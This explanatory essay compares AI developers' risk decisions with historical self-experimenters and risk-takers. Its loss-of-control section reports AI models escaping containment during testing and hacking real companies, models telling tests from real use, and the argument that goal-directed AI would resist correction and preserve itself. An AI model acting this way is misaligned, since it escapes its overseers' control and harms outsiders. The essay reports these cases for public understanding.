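# Risk-taking and precaution in the development of powerful technologies

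## What norms of risk and precaution are

Norms of risk and precaution are shared expectations about when a person or an organization may take a dangerous step, including who may decide to go ahead, on what evidence, and at whose risk. Physicians, physicists, engineers and biologists have all had to settle these questions, usually when their work promised a large benefit and nobody could rule out serious harm. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now have to settle them too. The most extreme case is a project that might harm the entire world. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, raises the questions of who should decide whether such a project proceeds and how much risk of human extinction they should accept.

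A norm differs from private caution because other people uphold it. If a driver speeds past a school, her neighbors think less of her, her insurer may raise her premium, and a court can take away her license. Researchers and companies face similar pressures from colleagues, funders, professional rules and the law. Funders can make advice nearly binding, as the US National Institutes of Health did when it required grant recipients to follow the safety guidelines of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

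### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a moving car. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk this way for harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for AI to the broader one in ISO 31000, which counts opportunities as well as losses.

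A town can remove the hazard of traffic from a street by closing it to cars, or keep the hazard and lower the risk by setting a speed limit. Engineers call removing a hazard "inherent safety" and generally prefer it to lowering the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that they do so because, as long as a hazard exists, some unforeseen chain of events can still set it off.

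In many technical fields, "risk" means the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, often measured in deaths. Suppose a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and a tanker truck has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected toll is 0.001 deaths for the car and 0.0005 for the truck, so the truck is half as risky by this measure. Many people would still rather live with the car, because they give extra weight to avoiding a large disaster. Critics object to a strict rule of minimizing expected deaths because it forbids this preference. The disagreement matters much more for a technology whose worst outcome might be enormous than it does for traffic.

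The multiplication also requires a probability. Decision theorists use the term *uncertainty* when reliable probabilities are unavailable or only partly known. Ordinary cars have long accident records, but for a car with a new type of steering system, there are only expert guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that probabilities are fully known only in textbook cases such as fair dice, so treating a real probability as known is always a simplification. This simplification is reasonable for a part with years of recorded use, but not for a new type of part.

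Norms of precaution include standards for how much evidence of danger is enough to justify caution. Suppose a driver hears her brakes grinding. She could err by staying home when the brakes are fine or by driving when they are not. Scientists usually guard more against false alarms than against missed dangers, because they don't want to accept effects that don't exist. When a missed danger could kill someone, the balance can shift, and evidence too weak to establish a scientific finding may be strong enough to justify not driving.

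Harms also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A mechanic can repair a dented door, but nobody can reverse a pedestrian's death. When harm is reversible, the driver or the carmaker can learn from it, correct the fault and try again. Decisions about products also differ in whether they can be reversed. A carmaker can recall a model with bad brakes, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that developers cannot recall an "open-weight" AI model. Its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, are by then on other people's computers.

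### Taking a risk and imposing one

A driver who leaves her seat belt off takes a risk. When she speeds through town, she imposes one on the people crossing the street, exposing them to a chance of harm whether or not they have agreed to it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, notes that societal risks, such as those from a liquefied natural gas plant, tend to be imposed, while individual risks, such as those from a fatty diet, are more a matter of choice. Imposed risks are more controversial because people have less choice about them.

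Philosophers have not found a clear rule for when imposing a risk is acceptable. Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a harm that would violate someone's rights also violates those rights. If it does, nobody may drive, since every trip slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies. Requiring actual consent does not solve the problem, because any resident could then veto every driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one partial answer, reciprocity. A pedestrian accepts the risk from drivers because she may drive too, and because the whole arrangement, if it is fair, works to her advantage.

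That answer only partly applies to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, so many of those at risk also benefit. But hardly any of them could impose a comparable risk on the developers, and people who never use the technology would also be harmed by a catastrophe. The case for imposing the risk therefore has to rest on the benefits, compensation, or some form of public consent.

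### The six norms

Scientists and engineers have developed several norms for such decisions. Six matter most here, and each has a counterpart in driving.

- Try it on yourself first. The designer of a new brake drives the first car, much as some medical researchers have tested dangers on their own bodies. Self-experimentation answers the problem that the person who decides is often not the person who gets hurt.
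- Test in stages. The car goes from an empty track to a quiet road and only then into town, and a bad result at any point stops the next step. This helps where only experience can reveal the faults, since it keeps the early mistakes small.
- Calculate the worst case. Some failures leave nobody to learn from them, so the work has to happen on paper, as when physicists checked before the Trinity test of 1945 that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.
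- Keep below a numerical limit. The town bars any vehicle whose chance of a fatal crash exceeds a stated figure. A tolerability limit of this sort, if the town fixes it early, makes it harder to decide what counts as "safe enough" after seeing the results.
- Put the burden of proof on the developer. The carmaker must show that the brakes work; the town need not show that they fail. This is a demanding version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules on which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. It answers the problem that proof of a danger may come only after the damage.
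- Stop until more is known. If every carmaker keeps a suspect steering system off the road while engineers examine it, none loses ground to a less careful rival. An agreed stop across a whole field is a moratorium; a stop by one developer in its own work is a pause.

### How a frontier AI model comes about

A carmaker makes decisions at the fairly distinct stages of design, prototype and sale, while an AI developer's steps overlap more. A norm could apply at any of the developer's steps.

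Developers build a frontier model as a large network of simple processing units that learns from examples, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Software adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes a mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first collect and clean the data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

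Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One important method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. The reward can come from human judgments of the model's answers, or from an automatic check that a proof or a piece of code is correct. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an AI agent.

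Between rounds of training, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to act. Some have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that oblige the company to add safeguards or stop once a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous ability.

A company can then use the model internally, though outsiders know little about how companies do this. It can release the model to customers through its own servers, where the company can still monitor, change or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, which it cannot then recall. Monitoring and updates continue after release.

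A safety norm that applies only from release, when the public gets the product, may come too late. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, mentions frontier models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that one of the models in Anthropic's disclosure of such cases was an internal research model. An evaluation can thus put outsiders at risk, just as a prototype car on a public road can hit someone before the carmaker has sold any.

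### Loss of control, and why people disagree about it

Many dangers of AI resemble familiar ones, such as criminals using a capable tool. A less familiar danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By analogy, a skid that the driver corrects would be at most a lapse under the first definition and would fall well short of the second.

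Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe case. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

The tendency is the least intuitive of the three, and it need not involve malice. Training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want, and a model can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of to the coin, and nobody could tell the difference during training.

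A further argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist correction. If its goal were wrong and it were much more capable than the people trying to stop it, the harm might be irreversible.

Some people who expect such capable systems soon are building them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if progress continued at its recent pace, AI would outdo humans at essentially everything within a few years. Veiga reports that in September he warned that swarms of AI agents could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,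 which has long warned of such outcomes, told TVW that with current methods superintelligent AI "would go catastrophically wrong." He said the median AI researcher surveyed saw about a 10 percent chance that the technology kills everyone. AI Impacts had reported 5 to 10 percent in 2023, depending on how the question was worded.

Others think the fear is misplaced. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger." The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, the car and the internet, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). If they are right, the example of the driver in the town is a closer guide to AI than the atomic bomb is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal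 Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that outside controls could contain a system whose goals are wrong. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a position between the camps, arguing that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition but that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and found loss of control "weakly plausible." The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the evidence pointed toward danger, but it came from artificial settings and systems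 no newer than mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control, but their evidence was published before December 2025 and so predates the break-ins of 2026.

More research may only partly close the gap. The most realistic test of whether a system would escape human control is to give it a real chance to do so, and Uuk and colleagues accept that responsible researchers may never be able to run such tests for the most dangerous properties. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers also have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. Developers who go ahead are therefore deciding under uncertainty in the strict sense, more like the driver with the untried steering system than the one with decades of accident records.

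## Researchers who tested dangers on themselves

Doctors have deliberately exposed themselves to diseases, drugs and vaccines since at least the eighteenth century. Self-experimentation appeals to them partly because it seems to impose no risk on anyone else. It can also win trust. In 1897 the bacteriologist Waldemar Haffkine, who was trying to control plague in India, injected himself with three times the normal dose of his own vaccine in front of students at a Bombay medical college, and ran a high fever. *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) explains that he hoped to persuade a skeptical medical service and the people of the city.

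Self-testing became a norm, though a contested one. An 1886 medical notice, *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, called the man who inoculates himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one." But Tom Rivers, a leading American virologist of the twentieth century, thought researchers should always try a new vaccine on themselves first.

### Doctors who infected themselves

In 1892, the year of a large cholera outbreak in Hamburg, the German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a broth of cholera bacilli. He and Robert Koch disagreed over whether quarantine could stop the disease. Koch blamed the bacillus, while Pettenkofer thought it could not cause serious illness on its own. Pettenkofer got the culture from one of Koch's colleagues and turned down his students' offer to drink it for him. He said that if he died, he would die for science like a soldier on the field of honor,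 but he came down with only a mild case.

Other doctors who tried the same thing that year had different results. Rudolf Emmerich became sicker than the patient whose bacilli he had swallowed. Elie Metchnikoff, working in France, first neutralized his stomach acid, which would have killed many of the bacteria, but still had no symptoms. In 1900 Germany passed an epidemic law that followed Koch's view.

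Doctors in Peru knew of a skin disease, verruga peruana, and a far deadlier illness, Oroya fever. In 1885 Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, inoculated himself with blood from a verruga patient's skin lesion. He developed Oroya fever and died, and his death was the evidence that a single infection caused both conditions. Doctors now call the infection Carrión's disease. In 1937 Maxime Kuczyński-Godard, a doctor in Peru, injected himself with the bacterium that causes it, caught Oroya fever, and survived without antibiotics.

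The best-known deaths came from yellow fever. In 1900 Major Walter Reed led a US Army team to Cuba to find out how the disease spread. One theory, which many doctors thought absurd, was that mosquitoes spread it. According to *DIY research* (Gaw, 2014), the team decided to experiment on themselves before asking for volunteers. James Carroll let mosquitoes that had fed on patients bite him. He became severely ill and recovered, though the illness may have caused the heart damage that killed him in 1907. Jesse Lazear died of yellow fever at 34.

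Reed was in Washington at the time. He had said that submitting to the same risk was the best justification for experimenting on others, but he never did so himself. Brabin and Brabin suggest that the Surgeon General may have advised or ordered him not to.

Accounts differ on how Lazear caught the disease. Gaw describes a planned experiment in which the team let infected mosquitoes feed on both men. Brabin and Brabin say Lazear let a mosquito finish feeding on him, which fits the version in which it landed by chance and he chose not to brush it off. If that version is right, his death was weak evidence for the mosquito theory, since he worked around patients and could have been exposed another way.

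Robert Cook, a doctor, slept in the beds of people who had died of yellow fever and ate from their plates. He stayed well, while others fell ill after mosquito bites, which was evidence that mosquitoes spread the disease and contact did not. In 1901 Clara Maass, an American nurse, died after volunteering to be bitten. Her death caused a public outcry, and the authorities stopped all yellow fever experiments on people.

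In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused peptic ulcers, which would mean doctors could treat ulcers with antibiotics instead of surgery. Many colleagues found the idea laughable. Marshall tried to infect animals and failed, so he drank a culture of the bacteria himself, without telling an ethics committee or his wife. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Acceptance still took about ten years, and he and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

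Marshall's illness was short, but he could not have known it would be. When Arthur Morris repeated the experiment in New Zealand in 1987, he had significant abdominal pain, and his infection lasted more than three years.

### Doctors who tested what a body can stand

Some self-experimenters tested whether a person could survive a procedure or a physical strain. In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a German medical resident, pushed a urinary catheter into a vein in his arm, threaded it into the right atrium of his heart, and took an X-ray to prove it was there. His employer dismissed him, according to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a review of small studies in human volunteers. Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists* says his work went largely unrecognized until André Cournand and Dickinson Richards refined the technique. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

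Forssmann showed that a person can survive a catheter in the heart, but testing it on himself could not show how often it would cause bleeding, infection or a dangerous heart rhythm in sick patients. Other people had to establish those rates by working on many more hearts.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane tested the effects of gases and pressure on himself. His father, John Scott Haldane, had done the same with the gases that killed miners. After the submarine *Thetis* sank in 1939 with the loss of 99 lives, Haldane and several colleagues shut themselves in a steel chamber and breathed air increasingly rich in carbon dioxide, to learn what trapped sailors could endure and still escape. They went on to test high pressure and oxygen. Breathing oxygen under pressure can cause convulsions, and one convulsion injured Haldane's spine.

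This was a better design than swallowing a single dose. Raising the exposure gradually let the group see where symptoms began, and taking turns let them see how much people differed.

John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force physician, tested on himself how much sudden braking a pilot could survive. He rode a rocket sled many times at increasing speeds, breaking bones in the process. On his last ride, in New Mexico in December 1954, he reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in about 1.4 seconds, with a peak force of more than 40 times his own weight. The blood vessels in his eyes burst, and he temporarily lost his sight. His survival alone disproved aircraft designers' long-held assumption that people could not survive much more than 18 times their weight. But Stapp was fit and wore a carefully built harness, so his ride could not show what an average passenger would survive.

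### What one subject can show

Pettenkofer and Marshall each relied on a single subject, himself, to test a claim about a bacterium. Pettenkofer wanted to show that the cholera bacterium could not cause the disease on its own, and he was wrong even though he survived drinking it. Marshall correctly believed that Helicobacter pylori could cause stomach disease in a healthy person, and he fell ill after swallowing it.

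A single case can refute a general claim but cannot establish one. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* defends its single-subject design on these grounds. Marshall's critics doubted that the bacterium could cause disease in a healthy stomach. He swallowed it and his stomach became inflamed, which is hard to explain if they were right. Coincidence was still possible, but Morris's result made it much less likely.

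Pettenkofer wanted his mild illness to support the general claim that the bacillus alone does not cause serious cholera. It showed only that the bacillus does not make everyone seriously ill. Koch could accept that, because people differ in their immunity and in the dose that gets past their stomach acid. Emmerich's severe illness was stronger evidence against the theory than Pettenkofer's mild one was for it. Pettenkofer wasn't entirely mistaken, and Brabin and Brabin cite a recent reappraisal that partly supports him. But one man's survival could not show how much the other conditions mattered, or whether Germany could do without quarantine.

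Marshall's result was also limited, because he developed gastritis but not an ulcer. Researchers had to follow patients to show that the bacterium caused ulcers and that antibiotics would cure them, which is partly why acceptance took so long.

A self-experiment that wrongly suggests something is safe can harm far more people than the experimenter. In the early nineteenth century, several doctors drank the black vomit of yellow fever patients or rubbed it into their skin to test whether the disease was contagious. Brabin and Brabin found no ill effects in any of the early yellow fever self-experiments with a recorded outcome. The doctors were testing the wrong route of transmission, since mosquitoes carry the disease, yet their good health helped discredit quarantine. Nicolas Chervin, who drank large amounts of the vomit, wrote a report that led the French Academy to stop the quarantine laws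 in 1828.

Self-experiments can also mislead when the researcher falls ill. In 1767 the surgeon John Hunter probably infected himself with pus from a patient with gonorrhea. He developed a syphilitic sore, which seemed to show that gonorrhea and syphilis were the same disease. The patient probably had both, but Hunter could not have discovered this from one subject and an impure sample.

The problem is worst for rare harms. If a vaccine injures a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that *n* people all escape injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming their risks are equal and independent. Suppose the vaccine paralyzes 1 person in 1,000. An inventor who tries it has a 99.9 percent chance of not being paralyzed. A researcher would need about 3,000 subjects for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

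In the 1930s, John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each injected himself with his own polio vaccine and suffered nothing worse than local inflammation. Both vaccines later caused polio in some children. Adults may react differently from children, so even a test on a large group of doctors might have missed the danger.

### How often it killed

Weisse (2012), in *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research*, tried to find out how common and how dangerous the practice had been. He took 514 cases from two books, dropped the 49 from before 1800, and divided the remaining 465 into fifty-year periods. Self-experiments were most frequent in the first half of the twentieth century. Eight of the experimenters died, or about 1.7 percent.

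Weisse could count only cases that somebody had recorded and that an author had then found interesting enough to put in a book, so this figure is not the chance of dying in a self-experiment. Suppose that doctors carried out another 500 self-experiments that neither book mentions. The true death rate would be 0.8 percent if none of those doctors died and 3.9 percent if 30 did, and nobody knows which is closer.

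The recorded cases appear not to be a fair sample. Discover's *These five doctors experimented on themselves and made big breakthroughs* reports that 89 percent of recorded self-experiments supported the experimenter's hypothesis. Medical ideas do not usually do that well on their first test, so it is more likely that doctors whose experiments failed often kept quiet and that authors preferred stories with a discovery in them.

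Eight deaths also looks like an undercount. Brabin and Brabin, who covered only infections, found 182 self-experiments between 1767 and 2022, and the deaths they report add up to 11, or 6 percent of the experiments. The two surveys cover somewhat different years, and they may differ on which deaths to count, since a doctor who gives himself syphilis may not die of it until many years later. Still, a survey of all medicine should not find fewer deaths than a survey of one part of it. Brabin and Brabin think their list may itself be too short, because nobody kept a register.

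Some deaths are hard to classify. *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, an 1888 notice, describes a physician who was recording the effects of cocaine on himself when he shot himself in the head. The writer supposed that the drug had caused temporary insanity. Someone compiling a list of self-experiments could easily count his death as a suicide instead.

The 1.7 percent figure is also per experiment, and some doctors did more than one. The Italian physician Salvatore Calandruccio gave himself almost every harmful human parasite then found in Sicily. If each experiment carried a 1.7 percent risk of death, a doctor who did ten would have about a 16 percent chance of dying from one of them.

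### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

In 1947 the judges who had tried Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners set out the ten principles for research on people now known as the Nuremberg Code. Article 5 bars any experiment if there is reason beforehand to believe that it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects."

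Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, argues that the Code should not have included an exception for experiments in which the physicians shared the danger. He traces the exception to the prosecution's fear that the defendants would cite American military research, above all Reed's yellow fever experiments, as proof that the United States had also knowingly risked its subjects' lives. Both of the main doctors who advised the prosecution proposed wording that mentioned the yellow fever work. The exception would distinguish the American experiments from those of the defendants. Reed's work was an awkward precedent, however, because he had not been a subject himself.

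Annas argues, independently of this history, that an investigator's participation in life-threatening research "adds nothing to the ethical analysis." Suppose a researcher plans an experiment that will probably kill some of its twenty volunteers. If she joins them, the experiment endangers twenty-one people, and the other twenty are no safer. Her willingness may show that she is sincere, but she can be sincere and still be wrong. Annas thinks the yellow fever studies were unethical because they could be expected to kill subjects who were not investigators.

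This argument is convincing for any experiment that includes other people, but less convincing when the researcher is the only subject, because then no risk is imposed on anyone else. Annas dismisses that case on different grounds, denying that it is research and calling it "self indulgence." That seems too quick, because Marshall was his own only subject and what he learned changed the treatment of a common disease.

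Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, better handle the case of a researcher who experiments alone, by separating whether she may perform the experiment from whether a journal may publish it. A competent adult who endangers only herself has a strong claim to be left alone. Once she offers the result as science, other people may act on it, and she has to meet the usual standards: she understood what she was doing, the risk was reasonable, and she endangered no one else. On this view, self-experimenters get neither a special exemption nor a special ban.

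The practice can also put pressure on junior colleagues. *Self-Experimentation*, an article on its ethics, notes that science is now mostly teamwork, so an assistant may find it hard to refuse when the head of the laboratory takes part. Reed's commission is an uncomfortable example, because Reed stayed out of the experiments while his subordinates took part. Pettenkofer did better when he turned his students down. The same article argues that an investigator's willingness to take a risk is a poor guide to what lay volunteers should accept, because she may be unusually tolerant of risk or medically atypical.

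A researcher can also treat a test on himself as permission to test other people. In 1986 the French scientist Daniel Zagury injected himself with an experimental AIDS vaccine and had no symptoms. The Daily Herald reports that he soon gave it to a small group of children in Zaire, and that three adults died after later receiving the product. Investigators eventually dropped a case against him, but the US National Institutes of Health restricted its collaborations with him.

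Some scientists defend self-experimentation as ethical and scientifically legitimate, pointing to its record of discoveries. Proto (2017) counts a dozen Nobel laureates among self-experimenters. That number somewhat overstates the method's success. Ronald Ross won his prize for showing how malaria spreads, but his self-experiment failed. He swallowed cells from a mosquito's gut because he mistakenly believed that people caught malaria by drinking infected water.

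Defenders of self-experimentation have a stronger argument about oversight. Ethics committees exist largely because researchers know more than their subjects and expose them to risks for other people's benefit. A critic quoted on a BMJ blog argues that neither reason applies when researcher and subject are the same person, so requiring a committee to approve every self-experiment in advance is excessive paternalism. The blogger was not much troubled by such mild paternalism. The critic is right about consent, but a committee might still catch a badly designed experiment or a danger to people nearby.

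### Self-experiments since 2020

Self-experimentation with infections declined over the twentieth century as laboratory tests improved and regulators began to require randomized trials. It never stopped completely, and COVID-19 drew new attention to it. In 2020 a group of scientists and volunteers, the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, set out to make a vaccine that its members could spray into their own noses. Critics worried that even if the spray itself was harmless, a member who wrongly believed it worked might take fewer precautions and infect other people.

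In China, the psychiatrist Chuanjun Zhuo took the Sinovac vaccine before proposing to study it in patients with psychosis, and 15 psychiatrists on his team took it too. They remained well. A test on 16 people gives somewhat better evidence than a test on one, but it can easily miss a harm that affects 1 person in 100. It is also unclear how free each of the 15 felt to refuse.

Beata Halassy, a virologist, treated her own breast cancer with viruses after it came back for a second time in 2020 and spread into the chest muscle. In her own laboratory she grew a measles vaccine strain and a livestock virus that causes at worst flu-like symptoms in people, and she injected both into the tumor. Her oncologist knew of the plan and agreed to step in if the treatment went badly. Within two months the tumor had shrunk considerably and come free of the muscle, and surgeons removed it. When she and her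 colleagues published the case in 2024, she had been free of cancer for 45 months.

She also had surgery and further drug treatment, so her recovery can't be attributed to the viruses alone. The shrinkage before the operation is better evidence that they had an effect. Pugh and colleagues judge the risk reasonable, given her illness and the viruses' safety record, though they note that she used research-grade preparations without explaining why she didn't use purer clinical ones. Several journals had been reluctant to publish the report, partly because of fears that other patients would try unproven treatments before standard ones. The report warns against doing so.

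Ethics boards have no common approach to such cases. The Oxford Scientist's *The Regulation of Neuro-Hacking* describes a survey of 37 boards in Europe and the Americas. Two-thirds had no guidelines on self-experimentation, yet two-thirds said they would require a review. Halassy's own institution, however, told her she did not need one.

In late 2022, sixteen specialists from twelve countries, including self-experimenters, ethicists and regulators, answered three rounds of questions about self-experimentation. At least three-quarters agreed that it can provide preliminary evidence and speed up research, but also that it has limited scientific value and invites bias because investigators judge their own symptoms. They wanted ethics committees to offer a review but could not agree on whether it should be compulsory. They agreed that any medical product that starts this way should still go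 through clinical trials.

Halassy and Marshall make the best case for self-experimentation because they bore most of the danger themselves and could see within days or months whether something had gone wrong. A company that builds frontier AI cannot count on either condition. Its staff can use a new model before anyone else does, but AI models have hacked other companies during tests, and those companies had not volunteered. If the staff have no trouble with the model, they have learned that it did not hurt them, much like Kolmer and Brodie after their injections. That is little evidence about a rare failure among hundreds of millions of users.

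## Does sharing the danger make developers careful?

A pilot would die in a crash along with her passengers, so she has a strong reason to land safely, and they may find that reassuring. People who build a technology often share its dangers in the same way, which may seem to imply that they will keep those dangers low. If so, the public could worry less about advanced AI, because a global catastrophe would kill the developers too.

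Some people have been careless with dangers they created, even when they were exposed to those dangers themselves. Max Valier endangered his assistants, Louis Slotin his colleagues, Stockton Rush his passengers, and Thomas Midgley the public. These cases show that a personal stake doesn't always make people careful, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, since these people are well known because things went wrong.

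### Valier and Slotin

Valier, an Austrian who promoted rocketry in the 1920s, tested a liquid-fueled engine in Berlin on May 17, 1930. The engine was a steel tube mounted on a grocery scale. Two assistants opened the fuel and oxygen valves by hand while Valier lit the mixture with a blowtorch and added weights to the scale to measure the thrust. *Breaking the Chains of Gravity* (Teitel, 2015) describes two good tests that day and a third that failed and bent the equipment. One of the assistants, Walter Riedel, wanted to wait until the next day, but Valier insisted on one more try. Some of the fuel had formed a jelly with the liquid oxygen and stuck to the chamber wall. The engine exploded, and a fragment pierced Valier's pulmonary artery, killing him at 35.

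Valier had been sitting right in front of the engine without goggles or a protective wall. Popular Science's *Max Valier* explains that rocket builders then had little money for safety. Valier had also fallen out with the physicist Hermann Oberth, who wanted to test liquid-fueled rockets step by step. Valier preferred public demonstrations, which attracted sponsors and which he enjoyed. HistoryNet quotes him calling the acceleration of a rocket car "so delightful" that he wished for a dozen more ignitions.

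Other people took many of the risks in those demonstrations. A racing driver drove the first rocket car. A test pilot, Friedrich Stamer, flew a glider with two rockets attached and landed it in flames after an explosion. Valier let his wife drive his rocket sled, presumably because he thought it was safe, but it went fast enough to leave the ground.

Slotin was a physicist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. His work included measuring how close a plutonium core was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He did this by lowering a beryllium shell over the core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it. If the shell closed completely, the reaction would grow out of control and release a burst of radiation. Spacers were supposed to prevent this, but Slotin liked to remove them and hold the shell open with a screwdriver.

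On May 21, 1946, the screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the assembly apart, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation, and he died nine days later. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) puts his dose at about 2,100 rem, a unit of radiation exposure, and those of the seven other people in the room at between 37 and 360.

Slotin knew the danger well. Nine months before his own accident, his colleague Harry Daghlian had a fatal accident with the same core. According to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), the physicist Enrico Fermi had told Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he kept ignoring the safety rules. After Slotin's accident, another colleague, Philip Morrison, wrote of the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" in a letter included in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*.

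In *The blue flash*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) thinks the test was closer to an improvised demonstration, and speculates that having an audience made a mistake more likely. One onlooker was Patrick Cleary, a security guard whose job was to keep the plutonium sphere in sight. He later said he had not known what it was.

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped testing such assemblies by hand and moved the operators about a quarter of a mile away. People kept making mistakes, and McLaughlin and colleagues list five more accidents there with metal assemblies between 1951 and 1960. In 1952, two people independently made a calculation error, and nobody had plotted the graph that the rules required. The machine put together too much uranium and set off a chain reaction, but none of the staff received any radiation. The laboratory had made its experiments safer by moving the experimenters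 away from the danger rather than making them share it.

### Rush and Midgley

Rush founded OceanGate and piloted its submersible, *Titan*, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In June 2023 *Titan* imploded, killing him and the four other people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's official investigation led to 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

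Investigators found that *Titan*'s design, certification, maintenance and inspection were all inadequate. According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, the vessel never underwent the standard independent review. Under financial pressure, OceanGate also stored it outdoors over a Canadian winter, and the changes in temperature weakened the hull. Deliso (2025) writes in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that Rush ignored repeated warnings about the danger.

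Rush's presence at the controls may have reassured his passengers, but it showed only that he trusted the hull. An independent inspection could have checked whether that trust was justified. The investigators did not think that sharing the danger excused him. The BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* quotes their finding that he "exhibited negligence that contributed to the deaths of four individuals." If he had lived, the investigators would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for possible criminal offenses.

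Midgley worked for General Motors, where he developed tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, after workers making the additive had died, he washed his hands in it in front of skeptical reporters. He told them he was taking no chance whatever, and would be taking none even if he did it every day. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* notes that he had recently spent several months in Florida recovering from lead poisoning.

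In a January 1923 letter cited in a KION news feature, Midgley mentioned having a touch of lead poisoning. His employer's partners also knew the liquid was dangerous. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a DuPont executive who in 1922 called it "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin."

The gasoline additive killed five workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* reports six deaths there and 11 more at General Motors and DuPont plants. Midgley blamed the workers, claiming that the additive became dangerous "due to carelessness of the men in handling it," according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*.

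His demonstration did not address the danger to the public, who would breathe small amounts of lead for decades. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. He was largely right. The systematic review attributes millions of early deaths to lead in gasoline, as well as lasting harm to children's intelligence. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that fifty years passed before scientific, legal and regulatory challenges had any influence.

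Midgley shared the danger, and it made him ill. But the possible profit was large. William Kovarik, a professor of communication who has studied the episode, reports that in 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could capture 20 percent of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

### How much risk a personal stake allows

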